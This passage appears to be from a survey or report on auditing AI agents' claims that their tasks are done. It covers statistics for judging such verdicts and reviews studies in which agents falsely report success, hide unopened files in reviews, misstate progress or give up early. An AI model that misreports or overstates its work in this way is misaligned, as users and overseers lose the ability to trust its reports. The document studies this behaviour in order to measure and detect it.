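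| | The action completed a level | It did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal_reached was true | 138 | 508 | 646 |
| goal_reached was false | 41 | 10,870 | 10,911 |
| Total | 179 | 11,378 | 11,557 |

Precision is 138/646, or 21%, so nearly four in five positive verdicts are wrong. But recall is 138/179, or 77%, and the false-positive rate is 508/11,378, or 4.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 17. A positive verdict therefore raises the odds that an action completes a level from about 1:64 to 1:3.7.

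Agreement measures understate how informative this function is. It agrees with the outcome on 95.2% of actions, while a function that always returned "false" would agree on 98.5%. Its kappa is 0.32, almost the same as UI-TARS's 0.30, although its likelihood ratio is ten times as high. Its kappa is low because the base rate is extreme, and at a 50% base rate it would be 0.73.

Doctors face the same situation when they test for rare diseases. Habibzadeh gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 7%. If 80% of 80-year-old men with certain symptoms have the disease, a positive result for one of them means about a 98% chance of cancer. For a 25-year-old whose prior chance is 0.5%, the same result means a chance of just under 5%.

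Whether a precision of 21% is acceptable depends on how a positive verdict is used. In Twin, the planner stops searching at the first state that goal_reached accepts, so a false positive can produce a plan that ends too early. Skoutnev and colleagues found that games with low precision tended to be the ones where plans failed in the real game (a correlation of 0.77 across 22 games). If a positive only triggered a closer check, one correct alert in five would be good, given that fewer than one action in sixty completes a level.

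### Failures that were certified, and certified runs that failed

Kumar and colleagues' main finding is that 90% of the Qwen pipeline's failures (64 of 71) ended with a success claim. The pipeline made 331 success claims in total, so 19% of its claims (64 of 331) were false. The 90% figure is easy to misread as the share of claims that were false.

| | Qwen pipeline | UI-TARS | Twin's goal_reached |
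|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that were certified, *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 90% | 48% | 4.5% |
| Share of certified cases that failed, *b* / (*a* + *b*) | 19% | 55% | 79% |

The two rows rank the three systems in opposite orders. To convert one share into the other, write *F* for the false-positive rate, *P* for precision, *C* for coverage and *π* for the base rate. The number of false successes is *F* times the number of failures. It is also (1 − *P*) times the number of certified runs. Dividing both by *N* gives

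*F* × (1 − *π*) = (1 − *P*) × *C*, and so 1 − *P* = *F* × (1 − *π*) / *C*.

For the Qwen pipeline, the share of positive verdicts that are wrong is 0.901 × 0.197 / 0.917 = 0.193. This share is small despite the high false-positive rate because there are few failures. In Twin, almost every action is a "failure", so a false-positive rate of only 4.5% makes most positive verdicts wrong.

An operator deciding whether to accept a piece of finished work needs 1 − *P*, while someone deciding whether to rely on agents to report their own failures needs *F*. A report that gives only one of these should also give the base rate and coverage, so that readers can calculate the other.

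### When the model also states a confidence

Some harnesses ask the model for a probability alongside its verdict. The auditor should first convert every value to the probability that the goal was reached, so 90% confidence in failure becomes a 10% chance of success. The auditor should also record where the number came from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a confidence the model writes down and the probabilities it assigns to its own words can differ in how well they match the outcomes.

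Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the stated probability for run *i*, and let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the run is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Three measures are in common use:

- **Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts the runs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of runs: ECE = Σ (*n<sub>m</sub>* / *N*) × |share correct in bin *m* − average confidence in bin *m*|.
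- The **Brier score** is the average squared error, (1/*N*) × Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)². Lower is better.
- **AUROC** is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong run in which the correct run has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three models each get 80 of 100 runs right but state their confidence differently:

| Stated confidence | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
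|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 80% for every run | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Model B: 99% for the 80 correct runs, 98% for the 20 wrong ones | 0.188 | 0.192 | 1.00 |
| Model C: 90% for 80 runs (72 correct), 40% for 20 runs (8 correct) | 0 | 0.120 | 0.75 |

ECE shows how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Model A is another perfectly calibrated model whose confidence doesn't distinguish its correct runs from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) and *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) both describe this problem. ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Placing one between 98% and 99% raises Model B's ECE from 0.188 to 0.204, even though its answers are the same.

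The Brier score penalises both miscalibration and failure to separate right from wrong, so it puts Model C ahead of Model A. But it is easy to get a low score when nearly all runs have the same outcome. If 98% of runs are correct, a model that always says 98% scores 0.02. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* therefore reports a skill score, the improvement over always stating the base rate:

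skill = (*B*<sub>ref</sub> − *B*) / *B*<sub>ref</sub>, where *B* is the model's Brier score and *B*<sub>ref</sub> = *π* × (1 − *π*).

In the example *B*<sub>ref</sub> is 0.16, so the skill scores are 0 for Model A, −0.20 for Model B and 0.25 for Model C.

AUROC measures only the ranking, so it stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the order, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. That is why Model B gets a perfect score despite stating 98% for runs that all failed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment for this reason. For an audit of verdicts, though, ranking is at least as important. A developer could use some graded runs to find that a cutoff of 98.5% makes all of Model B's verdicts correct, whereas no cutoff can help Model A.

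A yes-or-no verdict also has an AUROC if "reached" is treated as the higher confidence. It equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, which is 0.51 for the Qwen pipeline, 0.69 for UI-TARS and 0.86 for Twin's function. Kumar and colleagues found that the number of tokens the Qwen pipeline wrote in a run predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80, so its logs contained much information about success that its verdicts did not.

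### Confidence intervals for a proportion

Each of these proportions comes from a limited number of runs and would change somewhat if the auditor drew new tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* independent runs:

*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

For the Qwen pipeline's precision, *n* is the number of certified runs (331), not the total number of runs (361). The interval is 80.7% ± 4.3 points, or 76% to 85%.

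This formula works badly for small samples and extreme proportions. In one of the Twin games, goal_reached was true twice and wrong both times, so the formula gives a precision of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals of this type with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval is a better default:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

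It gives 0% to 66% for the two wrong positives, which is a fair reflection of how little two results can show.

A proper test of lift compares certified runs with uncertified runs, which do not overlap. Comparing the interval for precision with the base rate is not a proper test, because the certified runs count toward both figures. The Qwen pipeline's uncertified runs were correct in 23 of 30 cases, with a Wilson interval of 59% to 88%. Its precision of 80.7% is well inside that range, so we can't conclude from these data that the verdict adds any information, but we can't rule out a modest amount either. For UI-TARS the difference is clear, with intervals of 38% to 52% for certified runs and 7% to 18% for uncertified ones.

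The rate for an empty group should be entered as "not available". *Actions with Receipts* (2026), an audit of agents that use tools, does this and prints the denominator next to each rate.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The formulas above require independent runs, and five runs of one task are not independent. If the task is easy for the agent, all five will probably succeed. If the task contains something misleading, the agent may make the same mistake and declare success every time. Kowalska and colleagues warn of the same problem with the two eyes of one dog, which are too alike to count as separate cases.

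Miller measured how related questions affect the standard error on ordinary benchmarks. In one that asks several questions about each passage, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. In another, which repeats each maths question in several languages, accounting for the repetition made it 1.9 times as large.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for the loss, which comes from survey research. With *n* runs per task and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same task, the variance grows by the factor

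design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*n* − 1).

Suppose an auditor runs 60 tasks five times each, and *ρ* is 0.6. The design effect is 3.4, so the 300 runs carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. For a success rate of 80%, the 95% interval is ±8.3 points, rather than the ±4.5 given by the formula for independent runs.

Precision, lift and kappa need a more flexible method, because the number of certified runs differs from task to task. The usual choice is a bootstrap that resamples tasks:

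1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, include all of its runs, certified or not.
3. Add up the four cells again and recalculate every measure.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, resamples whole groups in this way. *Actions with Receipts* resamples task identifiers and does not count repeated runs as extra tasks. Each redraw recalculates precision and the base rate together, so the interval for lift accounts for their overlap. An auditor comparing two agents on the same tasks should use the same draw for both in each round.

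A bootstrap cannot make up for having too few tasks. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. Twin has 25 games, and four of them produced half of the 508 false positives. Treating all 646 positives as independent would give a precision of 21% ± 3 points, even though precision in individual games ranged from 0% to 100%.

Running each task more times reduces the variance of the overall success rate, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, running each task *K* times and averaging the results multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of tasks, so reducing it requires more tasks.

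## How often agents' completion claims are true

The most useful audits compare an agent's claim with evidence that the agent's words cannot change, such as a database, a website's stored records or a log of the files it opened. Their headline figures range from 3% to 95%. Much of that spread arises because some figures are percentages of failed runs and others are percentages of claims.

### Customer-service agents

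In June 2026, Advani analysed 9,876 published conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark marks a conversation as correct if the final state of the simulated system matches the state the task requires.

False successes made up between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, but only 3% in telecom. These shares do not show how likely a claim of success is to be false, because that also depends on the number of true claims. Advani did not count those, because the labels for closing messages covered only the failed conversations. The last row of the table gives an estimate that assumes every successful conversation ended with a claim of success.

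| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conversations | 1,404 | 3,134 | 3,608 |
| Failed conversations | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False successes | about 177 | about 424 | 15 |
| False successes as a share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Base rate | 78% | 78% | 89% |
| Estimated share of claims that were false | 11% | 12% | 0.4% |

For the airline, the estimated share of completion claims that are false is 177 / (1,404 + 177), or about 11%. Precision would then be 89%, about 11 points above the base rate. An airline customer told that a refund had gone through would be right to believe it about nine times in ten, even though nearly half of the agents' failures ended with a claim of completion.

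Assuming that every correct conversation ended with a claim of success probably makes the agents look slightly too good. If only 80% of the correct airline conversations ended with a claim, 14% of airline claims would be false, or 18% if the roughly 67 failed conversations with ambiguous closing messages also counted as claims. The assumption is certainly wrong for some telecom tasks. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) count 20 that require the agent to transfer the customer to a human, and a transfer is not a claim that the problem is solved. But the estimated share of false telecom claims would stay below 1% even if half the correct conversations had ended without a claim.

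In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. Advani suggests that this second check may suppress false claims, and 79% of the telecom failures ended with an admission or a hand-off. But the benchmark has only one such domain, so the effect could equally come from the telecom tasks themselves.

The share of failures that ended in a false success also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its false successes, Qwen tended to reason that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Ranking the models by how often their claims are true would also require each model's number of successes, because a model that rarely fails could have a high share and still make few false claims.

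### Why the AppWorld figure is not a precision

Advani's second data set comes from AppWorld. It has 1,879 runs after excluding the two agent designs that always wrote "success" and another 3,120 runs with no status. Of these, 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes, with the status "success", and the other 454 had the status "fail".

All 1,879 of these runs had failed, so the 75.8% is the false-positive rate among failed runs with a recorded status. Precision, the share of "success" claims that are true, could be almost anything because the subset includes no correct runs. If the same agents had also written "success" in 475 correct runs, 25% of their claims would have been true. If they had written it in 1,425 correct runs, 50% would have been true.

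Agents in the subset reported a larger share of their failures as successes on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). The share was also higher for the music app Spotify (94.5%) than for Amazon (65.2%), where many tasks require an order or a payment. Advani's explanation is that a failure is harder to hide when the task must leave a visible change. The models in this part of the study were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all several generations old by late 2026, so the percentages themselves are weak evidence about current agents.

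### Whether another model can spot the false claims

Advani then tested five language models as judges on about 300 of the tau2-bench conversations. Each model, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether the agent had completed the task and reported its confidence. Advani ran each judge with five prompts, including one that told it to verify a list of criteria and one that left out the agent's closing message.

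The best combination, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, which the agent never had, and with it their best AUROC was 0.63.

Advani attributes this to the judges' preference for confident closing messages over admissions of failure. That preference is partly reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the best AUROC was still only 0.61 when the judges saw just the customer's requests and the tools' output, with none of the agent's words. They seem to have had trouble working out from the record whether the agent had made the right changes.

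Simple text classifiers did better. One weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are, then adds up the weights to score the conversation. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks outside its training data. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better, at 0.83. Another simple classifier took about a millisecond per conversation, compared with four seconds for a judge.

The classifiers learned vocabulary specific to each domain, and their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when they were trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, it recovered to about 0.8. Some of the original AUROC may also come from recognising the domain. Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a classifier that only identified telecom conversations would have an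 AUROC of about 0.71 on the full data.

Advani also reports that flagging the most suspicious 10% of conversations finds 72% of the false successes with a classifier and only 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The share of false successes in a test set equals the flag rate times the precision of the flags, divided by the share found:

- For the classifier, it is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%.
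- For the judge, it is 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%.

If 45% of a set are false successes, flagging 10% of the set can find at most 22% of them, so even a perfect judge would have looked much worse than the classifier. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the gap between 0.64 and roughly 0.83 is a better measure of the difference between the two.

Every run in the AppWorld test had failed, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 learned to predict whether a failing agent would write "success" or "fail". The best judge scored 0.54, but a judge that correctly called every run a failure would have had no reason to rank one above another. These results therefore do not concern the truth of the agents' claims.

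### Websites with planted obstacles

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (September 2026) found that 54–85% of the runs that text-based agents ended with the completion action had failed, depending on the model. Four of the six agents ended almost every run with that action. The study ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once with an obstacle that a competent user could get around, and kept everything else the same. A program checked the website's stored data at the end of each run.

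For agents that nearly always used the completion action, the study's failure rates follow almost automatically from its pass rates. The table compares the action's precision on the altered sites with the base rate.

| Agent | Pass rate, normal site | Base rate, altered site | Precision, altered site | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 44.5% | 46% | 1–2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 42.6% | 43% | 0 |
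| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 35.1% | 35% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33% | 15.2% | 15% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 31.6% | 45% | 13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 28.1% | 42% | 14 points |

For the two Gemini and two GPT agents, the completion action carried almost no information about the outcome. According to the study, the Claude agents used it less often but were not more accurate when they did. That is true of their precision, but they solved fewer tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a precision of 45% or 42% was an improvement on their base rates. Part of this improvement probably comes from runs in which the agent got stuck and never reached the end, so it need not reflect a judgement about the work.

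Some agents may have used the completion action just to stop. The study searched the final reasoning of its failed runs for words such as "saved", "submitted" and "confirmed". With three agents that worked from screenshots included, 1,887 failed runs ended with a completion action while a required change was missing, and in 1,454 of them the final reasoning contained such a word. In most of these runs, the agent therefore seems to have believed that it had succeeded, although a keyword search would also match "not saved".

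In one family of obstacles, the website returned a forged success message but left its data unchanged, so the agent could discover the problem only by looking at the data again. The six text-based agents failed 70% of these 504 runs, with failure rates for individual models ranging from 62% to 94%. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return request, received the forged confirmation and finished at its fifth step without opening the order's status page. It completed the same task on the normal site.

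The 54–85% failure rates were measured on websites designed to mislead, so they overstate the problem for ordinary use. If the four agents that nearly always finished on those sites also did so on the normal sites, between 28% and 67% of their completion actions on the normal sites would have been wrong.

### Claims about work that nobody did

Some completion claims are about the work itself rather than its result. In September 2026, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). They tested twelve models in 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' coding tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

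The ground truth was the log of tool calls. A file counted as opened if the tools' output included at least one line unique to that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model then compared each final report with the list of opened files. In the 774 incomplete runs, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 reports, did not mention the unopened files in 213, and admitted the review was incomplete in 152.

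Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, their headline figure. An audit of verdicts would count a false claim of a complete review as a false success, but not a report with no statement about coverage, because it contains no verdict to check.

Agents claimed 775 times that a review was complete, but only 366 reviews were, so the precision of these claims was at most 47%. The precision could be lower, because the study does not report how many of the 366 complete reviews came with such a claim. The base rate of complete reviews was 32%. The last column of the table gives the upper limit on precision for individual models, each with 100 runs.

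| Model | All files opened | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | False claim of a complete review | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 69% |

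The misleading category should be split into false claims and omissions. Grok 4.6's reports were misleading in 76% of incomplete reviews, but mostly because they did not mention coverage. It made the fewest false claims in the table.

A stricter definition of a complete review would lower all these precisions. Agents read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where they opened every file, they still read less than half of the lines.

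Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection to find out whether false claims had consequences. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional model instances that the main agent can give part of the work to. Requiring subagents led agents to open every file more often, so there were fewer incomplete reviews to misreport. But agents were no more honest about the reviews that remained incomplete. Depending on the model, 83–100% of these did not disclose the gap.

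These rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

### Progress reports before the end

An agent in a loop may have to report its progress many times before it finishes. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues added one rule to the telecom and retail tasks of tau2-bench. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They replayed the conversation up to each message in a fresh copy of the simulated system to find the true stage.

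Four of the eleven models tested on the full set of telecom tasks usually left out the tag stating which stage of the task they were in. Among the models that supplied it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in at least 87% of messages before acting and after completion, but in only 6–12% of messages in between. In the five models that were least accurate in this middle stage, 82–90% of the wrong tags there named a stage that had already passed, and the other 10–18% marked the task as complete too early.

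GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, often reported finished tasks as unfinished. Its tags were correct in all 726 messages it sent while a task was partly done, but in only 48% of the 135 it sent after completion. The wrong tags all named an earlier stage. It gave 65 true "completed" tags and at most one false one, so precision was at least 98% and recall was 48%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 also reported tasks as unfinished in a third to a half of the messages they sent after completion.

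Newer models may therefore make fewer false success claims but leave more real successes unreported. Part of this apparent caution could come from the word "completed". The models reported completion more often when the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved, so they may have treated that confirmation as part of completing the task, while the grader checked only the system's state.

GPT-6 Astra's result also depended on how the researchers read its replies. It wrapped its tags in a data format that their original program rejected, so the program counted all its reports as wrong.

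Wang and colleagues then used the reports to decide when a run stopped, in twelve scripted scenarios with eight models. The task completion rate was 13 points lower with a harness that relied on a progress tag than with one that stopped when the model made no further tool call. Of the runs that used the tag harness, 1.6% ended because the model reported completion too early, and 22.7% ended because it left out the tag. The two harnesses also gave different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule. The results suggest that, in some harnesses, missing reports can lower task completion more than false reports do.

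### Search agents and unverified answers

Question-answering agents often claim completion by giving an answer. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what such agents had established by the time they answered. In February 2026 the researchers collected 215 questions whose answers must each satisfy at least three separate conditions, for example a musician who fits several biographical clues.

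The model gpt-oss-120b evaluated each search step by step. For every candidate answer and every condition, it recorded whether the search results supported the condition and whether the agent treated the condition as met. An answer was "underverified" if the results contradicted or did not support at least one condition. In a check by human annotators, the evaluator's labels were 93% accurate.

Among six agents trained for search, between 52% and 95% of questions ended with an underverified answer. These are not rates of false claims, because an underverified answer can be right. Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate of the six, answered 57% of the questions correctly. Its results break down as follows, in per cent of all questions:

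| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every condition supported | 38 | 10 | 48 |
| At least one condition unsupported or contradicted | 19 | 33 | 52 |

When the search results supported every condition, the agent's answer was correct 79% of the time, compared with 37% when they did not. The agent gave an answer in both cases, so the presence of an answer did not show which case applied. A model with an explicit list of the conditions could tell the cases apart by reading the agent's search record.

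Ko and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent can reach this point. It may assert a condition without evidence, overlook evidence against it, repeat searches that add nothing, or stop without addressing the condition. Tongyi DeepResearch, a trained agent, stopped with an unaddressed condition in 33% of cases, compared with 55% for an untrained agent built on gpt-oss-20b, but it made unsupported assertions more often (20% against 7%). Training seems to have taught it to consider more of the conditions, but not to require evidence for each.

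### When newer robot agents stop

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot a tool for ending its task and reporting whether it had succeeded. They compared these reports with the state of the simulated house and found that agents sometimes reported success when they had failed.

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) covers more recent models, but its harness hardly allows such errors. The benchmark tests GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 30 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 900 episodes per model. An episode ends automatically when the task is complete. The agent can end it before then only by calling a tool named "give_up", and can make at most 150 decisions per episode.

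| | Successful episodes | Episodes the agent ended itself | Average decisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 311 | 460 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59 | 385 | 112 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 42 | 829 | 33 |

Only one of GPT-6 Astra's 460 voluntary stops came after a completed task. A decision to give up is a "not reached" verdict, so 459 of the 460 verdicts were right, and the 0.2% of stops that followed a completed task is not the precision of the model's "goal reached" verdicts. The high accuracy is weak evidence of good judgement, because the harness stops almost every successful episode before the agent can misjudge it.

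Lyu and colleagues' robot-arm benchmark, in which the agent ends the run and states whether it succeeded, is a better test of the same model, GPT-6 Astra. In that benchmark, 54 of the model's 57 success claims were correct. The two studies' tasks and harnesses differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither suggests that the model often declares robot tasks finished when they are not.

The agents may have given up too soon. In 264 of its 459 failed stops, GPT-6 Astra had used no more than 100 of its 150 decisions. Huang and colleagues trace 289 of the 459 to an error in carrying out a movement, and the agent often gave up after its motion planner rejected the positions it requested. Extra decisions would have helped only if it had found another way to move.

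### What causes false claims

Smyth and colleagues favour training as the explanation. If a grader sees only an agent's final report, a convincing account of unfinished work can earn the same reward as finished work, and admitting that the work is unfinished may earn less. They also consider the possibility that the grader was not at fault, but the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it.

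Smyth and colleagues did not test either version, but they cite OpenAI's account of why its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed the claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. The change was therefore not enough to prevent false claims in file reviews, but this does not refute the explanation, since other parts of the training may still reward the appearance of success. A direct test would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that the grader would check the work of only one.

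Experiments have come closer to testing whether agents fail to recheck the state before finishing. The browser study changed only the website, so its obstacles must have caused the drop in pass rates. On the obstacles that mainly require checking a result, the six text-based agents' pass rates fell by 25 to 39 points, compared with 10 points for people who attempted a smaller set of these tasks. The agents could have recovered by re-reading the data, but in the recorded runs some did not try. The study did not test the effect of requiring agents to re-read the data, so it shows that misleading messages cause failures but not how many of those failures re-reading would prevent.

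Agents' partial view of their environment could explain the false claims they make after a forged confirmation, at least when they have not yet checked it. This explanation does not fit the file reviews well, because the collections were small enough for each model to read in full and the record of opened files was already in the agent's context. It also cannot explain a case described by Wang and colleagues, in which an agent needed a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, measured 27.5, and declared the task done.

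They also tested the idea by telling models the true stage of the task before asking for a progress report. This could have closed at most a sixth of the gap between reports during the task and at its end in the six models where that gap was clear. However, most of the errors in that experiment were missing reports or tool calls made in place of a report, so it is weaker evidence about false claims of completion.

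Ko and colleagues tested more directly whether agents lose track of what they have verified. After every step, they gave search agents an updated list of which conditions the evidence supported. For an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, the share of questions with underverified answers fell from 76% to 50%, and accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. The fall in underverified answers may be partly an artefact, because the same model maintained the list and graded the result. The accuracy gain is more convincing because a different model judged it. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the agent with the most search training, accuracy rose by only 2 points and underverified answers hardly changed. Poor tracking therefore explains some of the errors that some agents make, but far fewer of Tongyi DeepResearch's.

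A model's claims of completion can also change while the task's true state stays the same. Wang and colleagues took scripted tasks with one step left, removed the tool needed for that step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models. The researchers made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Some models may also have reasonably taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over, but such a report would still cause a harness to stop with work left to do.

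## Testing whether a verdict is a check or a guess

A model can beat the base rate without inspecting its work. If it says "goal reached" on every task that looks easy, most of those verdicts will be right because the model usually succeeds at easy tasks, but they are still guesses about the task. A verdict is a check only if it depends on what happened in that run, so that the model would not have given it if the attempt had failed.

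### Cheap substitutes for a check

An auditor can compare a model's verdicts with substitutes that involve no checking at all.

| Substitute | How to produce it | What it means if the verdicts do no better |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reached" | Certify every run | The verdicts carry no information about the outcome |
| Prediction from the task description | Ask for a prediction before the run starts | The model could have given them without doing the work |
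| Shuffled verdicts | Exchange verdicts at random among attempts at the same task | They distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but not good attempts from bad ones |
| Old confidence, recalibrated | Convert the existing scores to observed success rates | A new way of asking has only changed the level of confidence |

The coding agent in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) almost always reported success at its business tasks, whether its solution was optimal, suboptimal or wrong. It got an error message when its code failed to run, but little feedback when the code ran but did the wrong thing for the business.

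Predictions from the task description are harder to beat. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a statistical model that uses only the problem statement to predict whether an agent will solve a programming task. The model reached an AUROC of 0.786, where 0.5 is chance. Part of that score probably comes from mixing agents of different ability. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUROC of 0.715 on that paper's own data from mixed agents, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. An auditor should therefore calculate this baseline for each agent separately.

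The usual way to recalibrate old confidence scores is Platt scaling, which turns a score *s* into a probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*αs* + *β*)</sup>),

with *α* and *β* fitted to graded runs. If *α* is positive, the order of the runs stays the same, and so does AUROC.

Asking the model again can even produce a less informative verdict. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) asked models in a separate turn whether their answers were correct. Gemini's replies had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.81 for the confidence it had stated earlier.

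### Predictions before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues compared reviews of finished work with predictions made before the work began. They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks whose fixes change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate instance of the same model estimated the chance of success.

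Before the work, the estimating model saw the task description and could explore the existing code. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch. In a variant of this review, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
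| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate was far too high. A constant estimate equal to each model's true success rate would have had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The ordinary reviews scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, and none of the other estimates in the table beat the constant either.

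The reviews also didn't appear to rank the attempts any better than the earlier predictions did. AUROC was slightly lower after the work for all three models, but the differences could be due to chance. GPT's 95% interval, for example, was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. So the data don't establish that seeing a patch makes a model's judgement worse.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of an internal setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

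This result applies to reviewers that can only read. Kaddour and colleagues did not let them run code or tests, as a programmer normally would to check a fix. Each reviewer was also a fresh instance of the model rather than the agent that had done the work.

### Lower confidence or better judgement

Looking for bugs brought the estimates closer to the true success rates. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Each bug-finding review cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

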